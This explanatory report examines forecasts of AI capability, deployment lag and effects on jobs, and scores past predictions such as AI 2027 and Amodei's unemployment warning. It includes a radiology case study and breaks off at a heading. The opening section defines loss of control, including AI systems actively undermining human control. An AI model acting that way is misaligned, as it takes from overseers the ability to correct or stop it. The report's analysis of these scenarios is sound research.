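# Forecasts of AI takeover and economic disruption, and the obstacles that slow deployment

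## What do these forecasts predict, and what is deployment lag?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks that otherwise take human thought, such as reading a document, writing a program or judging a photograph. Most recent predictions concern general-purpose AI, which the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. These predictions differ greatly. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites a suggestion by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. It also cites a budget model that estimates AI will raise US output by only 1.5% by 2035. The predictions differ partly because forecasters disagree and partly because they use the same name for different events.

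### Four events that share a name

"AI takeover" and "disruption" can each mean that AI becomes able to do the work, that firms and people use it, that jobs and output change, or that people lose control of AI.

Capability is what an AI system can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Deployment is putting an AI system to regular use in real work, and diffusion is the spread of that use across people, firms and industries over time. Deployment can begin out of public view through internal deployment, in which AI companies use their own models, including unreleased ones. Changes in jobs and output come from use. The extreme case is economic takeover, in which AI systems do most economically valuable work in place of people. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control as advanced AI systems coming to operate outside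 human control "with no clear path to regaining control". People might cede that control passively, or AI systems might actively undermine it.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish when a capability first exists, when it is used in products and workflows, and when it measurably affects society. They observe that computer scientists mostly forecast capability, while economists mostly forecast economic change. So a researcher who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most valuable work as well as people) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, also see "a long causal chain" between capability and economic change.

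AI researchers give very different dates depending on the question. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median answer for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Part of this 69-year gap probably reflects the wording, since Sarma and colleagues report that different phrasings of the same question can shift answers by ten to fifteen years. The gap is therefore probably not a direct measure of the delay that researchers expect between capability and use.

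Earlier technologies give a reason to expect some delay. Economists class electricity and computing as general-purpose technologies, which most industries use and which need other investments to be productive. Productivity gains from electrifying American factories came two to four decades after the first adoption, according to research that Sarma and colleagues review. They warn against assuming the same delay for AI, because cloud software can reach users almost at once.

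Loss of control does not require wide deployment, because a company could lose control of a model that it uses only internally while the rest of the economy stays the same. AI could also do most paid work while people keep the power to switch it off.

### One insurance claim, from test to payroll

Suppose a software company tests a new model on 5,000 closed claims for car damage, and the model reaches the same decision as experienced staff on 96% of them. AI can now do this task, but nobody's job has changed. The table traces the model's deployment at an invented insurer with 600 claims handlers. The dates are also invented, and in a real firm the steps would overlap.

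| Step | What has to happen | Done by |
|---|---|---|
| Test | The model matches staff decisions at acceptable cost and reliability | Month 0 |
| Product | The software company adds a screen for staff, a record of each decision and a way to pass a claim to a person | Month 6 |
| Approval | The insurer's lawyers and compliance staff accept the product, as does any regulator with a say | Month 10 |
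| Purchase | Managers run a pilot, find the money and sign a contract | Month 15 |
| Connection to existing systems | Engineers link the product to policy records, fraud checks and payments | Month 24 |
| Reorganisation | Managers decide which claims skip human review, retrain handlers and redraw teams | Month 42 |

AI settles its first real claim in month 24. By month 42 it is settling half of all claims, but the need for handlers has fallen by less than half because the software takes the easy claims first. A cracked windscreen needs minutes of a handler's time, while a disputed injury can need weeks. If the half that AI settles used to fill only a fifth of the handlers' hours, the insurer needs 480 handlers instead of 600. If the number of claims also grows by a tenth, it needs 528, or 72 fewer than before. With 48 people leaving in an ordinary year, the insurer can cut those 72 posts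 in eighteen months by not replacing leavers, which involves no layoffs and looks from outside like slow hiring.

A real insurer, the American company Travelers, shows a similar pattern. Its chief executive, Alan Schnitzer, told analysts in January 2026 that more than half of claims were eligible for straight-through processing, in which software carries a claim from start to finish without a handler, and that customers chose it about two-thirds of the time, according to the trade publication Carrier Management (2026). That is somewhat more than a third of all claims. Staff numbers in the claims call centres had fallen by a third. The company's AI voice agent can hardly have caused that fall, because Travelers had launched it only the week before. Schnitzer credited longer-term investment in automation and analytics.

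Travelers launched its AI voice agent for claims in eight states and extended it to the whole country within two months, according to OpenAI (2026), which supplies the underlying models. This is a supplier's account of its own customer, and the agent takes the first report of car damage, which is a narrower job than settling the claim. Still, the example suggests that rollout can take weeks at a firm that has already spent years preparing its systems.

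### Where the clock starts and stops

Deployment lag is the time from when AI can do a kind of work at acceptable cost and reliability to when it does a stated share of that work. Both points need to be defined carefully.

Deployment lag starts after the first impressive demonstration. Karger and colleagues told the people they surveyed to count a capability as achieved only if an AI system could do the work as cheaply and reliably as humans. If the invented model wrongly refuses payment to injured people in some of the 4% of claims where it disagrees with staff, it may not be reliable enough, in which case the lag has not started.

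The finish depends on the share of work that the forecaster chooses. First use, half of the work and nearly all of it are finishing lines that can lie years apart, and US statistics for 2026 show how much the choice matters:

- In the second quarter, 39.2% of employed adults had used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) for work in the previous week. These figures, in the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, come from a survey in which workers report their own use.
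- In the same survey, AI assisted 6.3% of all work hours and saved 2.2% of them.
- Among firms, 19.8% were using AI in some business function in early May, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). In finance and insurance the share was 33.9%.

AI looks well established if the measure is whether workers have tried it, but it has barely begun if the measure is whether it has taken over half of all working hours. Even the 6.3% figure counts hours in which a person was working with AI's help.

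Estimates of AI use also depend on how firms are counted. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, but 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees, because large firms use AI more. The wording of the question affects the result too. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked about AI use "in producing goods or services"; it now asks about use in any business function, which adds much office work. Firms' expectations are a poor substitute for data on actual use. In May, about 39% of finance and insurance firms expected to be using AI within six months. About the same share had expected this six months earlier, but use in the sector had not changed significantly in between.

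Adoption usually follows an S-shaped curve. For example, AI might settle 5% of the insurance industry's claims in the first year after one insurer starts using it, and 10% in the second. Its share then rises faster, passing 50% in year five and reaching 90% in year eight, before growth slows. Adoption starts slowly because few firms want to go first and the early product is rough. It speeds up once rivals can copy what worked and suppliers have fixed the worst faults. It slows again because the remaining claims are hard or belong to customers who insist on talking to a person, so AI's share may level off well short of 100%.

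If two years passed between the successful test and the first live claim, the deployment lag for this technology in this industry is two years measured to first use, seven years measured to half of the work, and ten years measured to nine-tenths of it.

Extrapolating from the early part of the curve can produce forecasts that are too slow or too fast. An observer in year two who draws a straight line from zero through 10% will expect AI to settle half of all claims in year ten, five years too late. If the observer instead assumes that use will keep doubling every year, as it did between years one and two, the forecast will exceed 100% of claims by year six.

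### Forecasts, scenarios and the most likely year

A forecast assigns a probability to an event, usually with a date. A scenario describes one way events could go, and its writer need not think it likely. A conditional forecast is a prediction of what will follow if something else happens first.

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, is a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and soon build AI that far surpasses people. Eli Lifland, one of its writers, says in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to come true, but a detailed story gives people specific hypotheses to examine, even if any particular one is unlikely. Sarma and colleagues recommend using AGI forecasts in a similar way, as military planners prepare for an attack without first agreeing how probable it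 is. A scenario that doesn't happen therefore counts less against its writers than a failed forecast would. It still counts somewhat in this case, because Lifland says nearly all of the team saw 2027 as the most likely year for events of this kind, or close to it.

A survey by Karger and colleagues shows how forecasts can change when they assume a particular scenario. They questioned economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records and the general public. When no scenario was specified, the median respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year. The researchers then described a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. They reminded respondents that the scenario described what AI could do, and that regulation, social norms or integration problems could delay its use. Under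 this scenario, economists forecast growth of 3.5% and a fall in the share of adults working or seeking work from 62% to 55% by 2050. These two forecasts apply only if the rapid scenario occurs. Experts' long-run forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive.

The conditions attached to a forecast are easy to miss. In its mid-2026 update, the AI Futures Project said that its dates now assume progress "as fast as is technically feasible", with no government stepping in to slow it down, and conceded that it had not been clear about this before. Its dates are therefore for when AI would reach a given capability without political delay, and don't cover when an insurer, for example, would change its staffing.

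The last distinction is between a median and a mode. A forecaster's median is the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened, and the mode is the single most likely date. If a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the remaining 45% spread thinly over later decades, the mode is 2027 and the median is 2029, when the running total first passes 50%. Long tails like this are common in technology forecasts because the earliest possible finish is today, while delays can last decades.

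The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* documents that several newspapers covering the group's revised dates mistakenly compared the old mode, 2027, with the new medians. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, had a median of 2028 when the scenario came out, and by January 2026 it had moved to December 2030. That is a delay of more than two years, which the mistaken comparison overstates by a year. Lifland's median moved from 2031 to the start of 2035.

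### What could hold use back

An obstacle, in the sense used here, is anything other than missing capability that delays deployment. There are four main kinds.

- Organisations have to change jobs, routines and computer systems before a new tool pays off.
- Law can require a licence, a test or a human signature, and can make a firm pay for the software's mistakes.
- Infrastructure sets a ceiling, because AI runs on chips in data centers that need electricity and somewhere to stand.
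- Public opposition can stop projects outright, for example through a moratorium, a temporary official ban, in this field usually on building or permitting data centers.

Companies may instead be slow to use AI because it is not yet good enough. From outside, an insurer whose lawyers are holding up the software looks much like one that tried it and found it inadequate. Sarma and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which experienced programmers worked 19% slower with early-2025 AI tools, while believing that the tools had made them 20% faster. If their employers had been slow to buy those tools, the tools' poor performance would have been enough to explain it. AI's usefulness can also change quickly. According to the AI Futures Project, a later study by METR, the research group that ran the trial, found that programmers worked 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI, and METR itself thought that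 range was too low.

Missing capability probably isn't the whole explanation, though. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that in 80% of US occupations, at least one in five workers use generative AI, but in most of those occupations fewer than half do. Some people use it for many more tasks than others who do similar work. Workers with similar tasks face much the same gaps in what the software can do, so something else must explain the difference in use.

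## How have the forecasts turned out so far?

By December 2026, AI capabilities had advanced faster than most of the recent forecasts, and AI companies' revenue had grown faster than most forecasts. Forecasts of upheaval in jobs and economic output have a more mixed record. Some older ones were wrong, and the boldest recent ones are for 2027 or later.

### Five famous forecasts

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. They were not capable of this in 1985, so his forecast of the technology was wrong. But he did not forecast mass unemployment. In the same book, he expected people to keep working wherever they held an advantage over machines.

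In 2013 two Oxford researchers, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation. With a group of machine-learning specialists, they judged whether 70 occupations could be automated. They then trained a statistical model on those judgements and used it to rate 702 occupations from descriptions of the skills each one needs. The 47% is the share of workers in occupations that the model rated at least 70% likely to be automatable, "perhaps" within "a decade or two". Frey and Osborne said that they were not predicting how many jobs would actually go, but many readers took the figure to mean that nearly half of all jobs would disappear. That prediction looks badly wrong so far, with unemployment at 4%. Employment figures can't test the original estimate, though, because it was about what is technically possible.

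In *Situational Awareness*, an essay series published in June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". By AGI he meant AI that can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. That date is still a year away, as is the earliest date he gave for a US government AGI project (2027 or 2028). He correctly predicted that investment would climb towards a trillion dollars a year. Companies' AI-related capital spending worldwide tops that figure in 2026, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). But he was wrong that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would fade as American companies kept their methods secret. In mid-2026 the best Chinese open-weight models were only about three to six months behind the leading models and cost far less to use.

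*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI overtakes the best human programmers in March 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. The changes it describes for late 2026 are much milder. AI has taken some jobs and created others, junior programmers are struggling to find work, and purchasing rules are slowing the US Defense Department's use of AI. A fairly calm labour market in December 2026 roughly matches this scenario.

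The fifth and best-known forecast came from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, or by May 2030 at the latest.

The table lists these alongside four forecasts by larger groups from Todd's (2026) review, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Benjamin Todd, who writes about when AGI might arrive, scored forecasts by AI researchers, company heads and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) against 18 months of progress.

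| Type of claim | Who and when | Prediction | Due | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Simon, 1965 | Machines can do any work a person can | 1985 | Failed |
| Capability | Aschenbrenner, 2024 | AI can do an AI researcher's work | 2027 | Not yet due |
| Capability | *AI 2027*, April 2025 | AI outperforms the best programmers | March 2027 | Not yet due |
| Capability | AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 | Far too slow: September 2026 |
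| Capability | Most members of an expert panel, 2025 | AI completes three-hour software tasks 80% of the time | End of 2026 | Too slow: April 2026 |
| Industry | Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Open-weight models fade | No exact date | Wrong so far |
| Revenue | *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Largest AI company earns $38bn a year | September 2026 | Too low: about $65bn |
| Revenue | Superforecasters, 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $90bn a year | End of 2026 | Too low: $100bn by July |
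| Use | Most forecasters, 2025 | AI assists 4% of work tasks | End of 2025 | Too low: 5.7% |
| Jobs | Frey and Osborne, 2013 | 47% of US jobs at high risk | 2023–2033 | No losses on that scale |
| Jobs | Amodei, May 2025 | Half of entry-level office jobs go; unemployment at 10–20% | May 2026 to May 2030 | Not yet due; unemployment at 4.0% |

### Most capability forecasts were too slow

FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. In August 2025 Todd joined an expert forecasting panel and predicted that AI would solve 32% of them by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Most of the panel expected less. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. For LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd predicted a score of 23% by the end of 2026, which was also well above the panel's average. AI scored 53% by the end of 2025.

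Forecasts of AI's "time horizon" have also been too low. This measure, from METR, is the length of software task that a model can complete at a given success rate, counted in the time a human expert would need. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in mid-January 2026 that the best model would complete 24-hour tasks half the time by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by early March the estimate for a new model had already reached about 12 hours, up from five. That estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, because METR's test contains few tasks that long.

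The largest miss was in mathematics. More than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, a list of famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI agents' computer-checked solution to one of those problems, on the equations of fluid flow. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) had put a 60% chance on AI solving such a problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2040. Todd had given only a 7% chance by the end of 2027, having assumed a wider gap between answering hard questions with known answers and finding new ideas.

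Todd gives two reasons why he underestimated progress. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often split the difference between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low benchmark scores. Results tend to follow a curve on which going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a model with a tiny score can be only a few steps from a high one.

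"Almost everyone" in Todd's title is a little strong, though. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI's progress during 2025. They followed AI closely, and half of them expected machines to beat humans at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also nearly exact on a test of machine-learning research. They guessed too low on a cybersecurity test (62% forecast, 82% actual) and too high on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs (88% forecast, 81% actual). People who already expected fast progress could evidently forecast one year ahead quite well. The big errors came from people who expected a slowdown or were forecasting further ahead.

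Naam (2026) raises a serious objection to scoring capability on benchmarks at all. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google have published on AI's performance in their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths in *AI 2027* are more than 110 times those either company reports. Estimates that extend METR's chart using newer benchmark scores are 33 times OpenAI's figures and 41 times Google's. Naam adds that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October.

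These company figures may partly reflect which jobs staff choose to hand over, and so understate what the models could do, but that alone is unlikely to explain a hundredfold gap. Much real work lacks the clear instructions and checkable answers that benchmark tasks have. So it is fair to conclude that AI beat most forecasts on tests, but much less clear that it beat them on the messy work that firms would pay for.

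### How the writers of *AI 2027* graded themselves

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that real progress has been about 65% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario. The group based this estimate on a multiplier for each numerical prediction, which is the speed of real progress divided by the speed in the scenario. For example, if the scenario had a quantity doubling in six months and it actually took twelve, the multiplier would be 0.5.

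Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. To keep these from dominating the result, the group first combined the multipliers within each category and then combined the categories, which gave 58–66%. Weighting all 15 predictions equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, so the headline number depends a good deal on how much weight computing power gets.

The individual results also vary. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20bn a year at the end of 2025, against $18bn in the scenario. Its valuation reached $500bn around October 2025, several months later than predicted. On SWE-bench Verified, the best model scored 74.5% in mid-2025, against a predicted 85%. AI was also speeding up AI research less than predicted, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the scenario's start. This shortfall matters most because all the dramatic events in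 the scenario's 2027 follow from AI speeding up AI research.

The scenario's rapid phase begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, reaching that point would take 32 months, which moves it to late 2027. After also allowing for slower growth in computing power and research staff, the AI Futures Project estimated that the rapid phase would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

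The group's estimate of the pace has since risen to about 75% in July 2026, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised it to 70–90% in August. Their own dates have also moved. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding went from 2029 in February to November 2027 in August, when Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. All three medians are later than March 2027, the scenario's first big date, so its own writers now think it will probably miss that date.

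A high score so far is also weak evidence that the rest of the scenario will come true, because up to the end of 2026 it mostly extends existing trends. A forecaster who expected no sudden acceleration could have written much of that part. The two kinds of forecast don't diverge until 2027.

### Revenue beat the forecasts but is small beside the economy

AI companies usually report annualised revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The 421 forecasters in Epoch AI's analysis, who were otherwise optimistic about AI, expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16bn in annualised revenue by the end of 2025, but the total was $30.4bn. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey. Epoch AI calculates that even from the correct figure, tripling revenue in a year would have given only about $19bn, whereas actual revenue grew almost fivefold.

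Most forecasts for 2026 were too low. Anthropic's revenue of about $65bn in September was already above the $55bn that *AI 2027* forecast for its leading company in 2026. Todd's own forecast, a median of $225bn for the leading companies by the end of the year, is one of the few that may turn out too high.

AI use at work also ran slightly ahead of expectations. Most forecasters thought AI would assist 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Todd predicted 12% by 2027. A survey found that AI assisted 6.3% of US work hours in the second quarter of 2026, so if the two measures are comparable, use would have to nearly double for Todd to be right. About 25% of US establishments now use AI, which Lichtenberg reports is 2.3 percentage points more than firms had predicted six months earlier.

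AI revenue has grown much faster than forecast while the wider economy has barely changed, mostly because that revenue is still small relative to the economy. Goldman Sachs puts US investment in AI hardware at $697bn above its 2022 level and equates that with 2.1% of GDP, which implies an economy of about $33 trillion. The $100bn that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning in July, from customers worldwide, equals 0.3% of that. Buyers presumably get more out of AI than they pay for it, so revenue understates the benefit. But revenue could double again and still be hard to detect in national statistics.

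### Jobs and output have changed little

US unemployment fell to 4.0% in November 2026, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). The economy lost 6,000 jobs that month, although analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. Unemployment fell anyway because the labour force, meaning people who have a job or are looking for one, shrank by 178,000. It had shrunk by a million over the year.

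Economists read these figures in opposite ways. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics sees an economy at or near full employment, in which firms can't find people to hire. That would be the reverse of what forecasts of mass displacement predict. But the unemployment rate leaves out anyone who has stopped looking for work. If AI were discouraging people from looking, it would be contributing to the shrinking of the labour force, and its effect would be hard to separate from those of retirement and changes in immigration.

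Layoffs that companies blame on AI are a more direct measure, though a flawed one. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 of them from May 2023 through October 2026, or about one worker in 800 in a labour force of roughly 170 million. The count includes only announced layoffs that the company attributed to AI, so it misses hiring freezes and jobs that are eliminated when someone leaves, which is how the invented insurer in the last section shed 72 claims handlers. But some companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

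The monthly count of announced job cuts attributed to AI is erratic. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, recorded 38,579 in May 2026, the most ever and about 40% of all cuts that month. In October it recorded 1,265, the fewest of the year. A forecast extrapolated from May would have been far too high for October.

Goldman's economists have also estimated the job losses that companies don't announce. One estimate, reported in June, put AI's net drag at about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries it affects. Goldman Sachs' *The jobs AI is likely to boost and those it may disrupt* estimates that AI cut payroll growth by about 16,000 jobs a month over a year and raised unemployment by 0.1 percentage points. The economists caution that the true effect is probably smaller, because this estimate doesn't fully count hiring to build data centers. Goldman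 estimates that construction jobs tied to data centers have risen 319,000 above trend since 2022. Those jobs end when the buildings are finished, and few will suit people laid off from office jobs such as marketing assistant.

The clearest signs of harm are among young people. Unemployment among recent US graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, according to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR). SIEPR thinks AI may be part of the cause but found no "jobs apocalypse" in the national data. Lichtenberg reports that unemployment is now higher among young technology workers than among technology workers overall, which fits a mild version of what *AI 2027* forecast for late 2026.

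Todd found that AI had no large effect on GDP by October 2026. Lichtenberg thinks AI looks for now more like an investment boom than a productivity revolution. The extra $697bn of hardware investment overstates what the boom adds to US output, because many of the chips are imported and GDP excludes imports. Forecasts of economic takeover depend on AI doing the work, rather than on investment.

### Amodei's warning, a year later

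In May 2026, Amodei gave a noticeably different account of AI and jobs while speaking beside Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*). He said that if AI automates 90% of a job, people do the remaining 10%, which expands to fill their time and makes them about ten times as productive.

Amodei drew on the Jevons paradox and Amdahl's law. Jevons, a 19th-century British economist, observed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal, because people found more uses for the cheaper power. If AI makes legal work cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that the number of lawyers rises. Amdahl's law, from computing, is that the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole. If AI drafts a contract in a minute but a lawyer needs a day to check it, the contract still takes about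 a day and the lawyer still has work.

Neither idea guarantees that jobs survive. The first requires demand to grow as fast as productivity. If each lawyer handles ten times as many cases and clients bring only three times as many, seven lawyers in ten are surplus. The second no longer holds once AI can also do the checking. Amodei himself cautioned that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and could strain the economy into "this big disruption". Lichtenberg suggests that Amodei may have changed his mind on the evidence, or may have found the old message too damaging while Anthropic was in a legal fight with the Pentagon. Either way, Amodei did not withdraw the warning.

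For Amodei's forecast to come true, unemployment would have to rise from 4% to at least 10%, the bottom of his range, which would put about ten million more Americans out of work. Spread evenly between now and May 2030, that is around 250,000 people a month, more than fifteen times Goldman's higher estimate of AI's current effect.

Job losses could also be concentrated in a short period. US unemployment doubled from 5% to 10% in less than two years during the financial crisis of 2007–2009. Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, finds that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). He expects AI to eventually displace about 9% of workers, with the layoffs probably coming in a recession. If he is right, low unemployment during an investment boom is only weak evidence about how many jobs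 AI will remove, and the next recession will be a better test of Amodei's warning.

### Which forecasts were too fast, and why they are the famous ones

The complaint that AI forecasts run too fast does fit the most prominent public predictions. The AI Forecast Ledger (2026), a website that grades what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI, had settled five by September 2026. It judged that only the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The four misses included OpenAI head Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, Amodei's that AI would soon write 90% of code, and an old one that radiologists would become obsolete.

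The correct forecast was only about capability, since it concerned a model taking an exam and didn't depend on employers doing anything. Three of the misses required organisations to change how they work by a certain date. A forecaster can be right about what the software will be able to do and still miss such a date by years, by not allowing time after a successful test for organisations to get approvals, connect the software to old systems and reorganise before they cut staff. These delays don't explain every miss. Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 was about capability, and the Ledger counts it as wrong.

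However, five predictions chosen for the attention they attracted are a poor sample. Fortune (2026) reported that one essay warning of AI's effect on jobs had 85 million views, and that Citrini Research, a finance newsletter, followed with a scenario in which unemployment passes 10%. Essays predicting that the labour market will look much the same next year are unlikely to spread as widely. Yet most experts hold moderate views, and the vast majority of forecasts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* fall far short of what the heads of AI companies have warned about.

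For example, suppose that 100 forecasters each name a different year, from 2027 to 2126, for some event, and that it happens in 2050. Then 23 forecasts were too early and 76 were too late. If newspapers quote only the five earliest, the public will wrongly remember that every forecast was too early.

Timing makes the distortion worse, because forecasts of early dates come due first. At the end of 2040 in this example, 14 forecasts have failed, none has succeeded and 86 are still open. A careful tally of settled forecasts would show that all of them were too early, even though most of the full set will turn out to be too late. The survey's forecast of 2054 for a major result in mathematics was also open, and nobody could count it as a mistake until September 2026.

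Todd's comparison covers a wider range of people and gives a different ranking. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI's progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. For the most part, only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, and not by much. What they said would happen in six months tended to take six to eighteen. Todd's sample is also slanted, since he had argued publicly in March 2025 for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and most of the questions he scored concern benchmarks and revenue, which have clear numbers and have risen fast. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on jobs or GDP by now.

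## What happened in radiology and driving, where the predictions are oldest?

Drivers and radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, were among the first workers whom prominent people expected AI to replace. Those forecasts are about ten years old. Software now reads some kinds of scan as well as a specialist, yet the number of radiologists has risen. Driverless cars now carry paying passengers in 14 US cities, years later than the companies promised.

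### Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that such networks would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten, according to a fuller quotation in Inside Story. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, separates Hinton's prediction about how well software would read images from his advice, which also assumed that hospitals would then need few new radiologists.

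The prediction came partly true. *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Mousa) recounts that in 2017 researchers released CheXNet, a model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Hinton said in 2025 his 2016 remark had concerned only image analysis, and that he now expects radiologists to work with AI.

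Following the advice would have been a serious mistake. Training takes five or six years, so a doctor who began in 2016 finished around 2022 and entered a shortage. The number of practising US radiologists grew by 12% between 2010 and 2022, to 38,306, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth*. The population grew almost as fast, so the number of radiologists per 100,000 people rose only from 11.1 to 11.5. More recently, an economist interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez estimated that the number of radiologists had grown by about 10% over the previous ten years.

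Radiology work has grown faster than staff. Caseloads rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025, and average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. The pay figure is uncertain because the survey behind it included only about 177 radiologists, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists earning an average of $571,000, up 9% year over year*. In 2026, US hospitals offered a record 1,478 radiology training positions, but fewer doctors applied than the year before, according to Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026).

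### Why software that reads scans has not replaced radiologists

Reading images is only part of a radiologist's job. Mousa cites a 2012 study in which staff radiologists at three hospitals spent 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. If AI halved the reading time in a department of 100 radiologists who divide their time this way, the department would need 82. If its workload of every kind then grew by 25%, it would need about 103.

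The 36% figure is an average from 2012 and does not fit every radiologist. Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist who co-founded an AI company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that he read 150 to 200 studies in a night shift. In a ten-hour shift, that is one every three or four minutes, which leaves little time for anything else. Someone with that job is much more exposed to software that reads scans than the average suggests.

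Payment rules sped up the adoption of computer-aided detection for mammograms (breast X-rays) in American clinics, but the software wasn't good enough to deliver the hoped-for benefits. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical devices, cleared it in 1998. From 2001 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, paid radiologists $7 extra to use it, and by 2010 they were using it on about 74% of mammograms. But when researchers compared 43 clinics, the seven that had installed the software were doing 20% more biopsies and finding no more cancer than before. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

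Newer models are much better but mostly narrow. In Mousa's account, each usually looks for one finding in one type of image, and accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from other hospitals. When British screening centres ran Google's mammography system on live cases at 12 sites, it flagged cases at a different rate than in earlier tests and needed recalibrating, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that tools for flagging possible problems can even slow radiologists down, because someone has to work out which flags are false.

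Approval, payment and liability rules all favour keeping a doctor. The maker of an assistive tool only has to show the FDA that the tool matches products already on sale. The maker of an autonomous tool has to prove that the software will reject any scan it can't handle, such as a blurred one. The public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read. Many malpractice insurers don't cover diagnoses that software makes alone, so a hospital that relied on such diagnoses would have to pay for errors itself.

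Some hospital managers think these rules are now the main obstacle. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, believes AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists". AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* answers that AI is not ready to replace them at scale, although about half of US radiologists now use it in some way.

### The Swedish mammography trial

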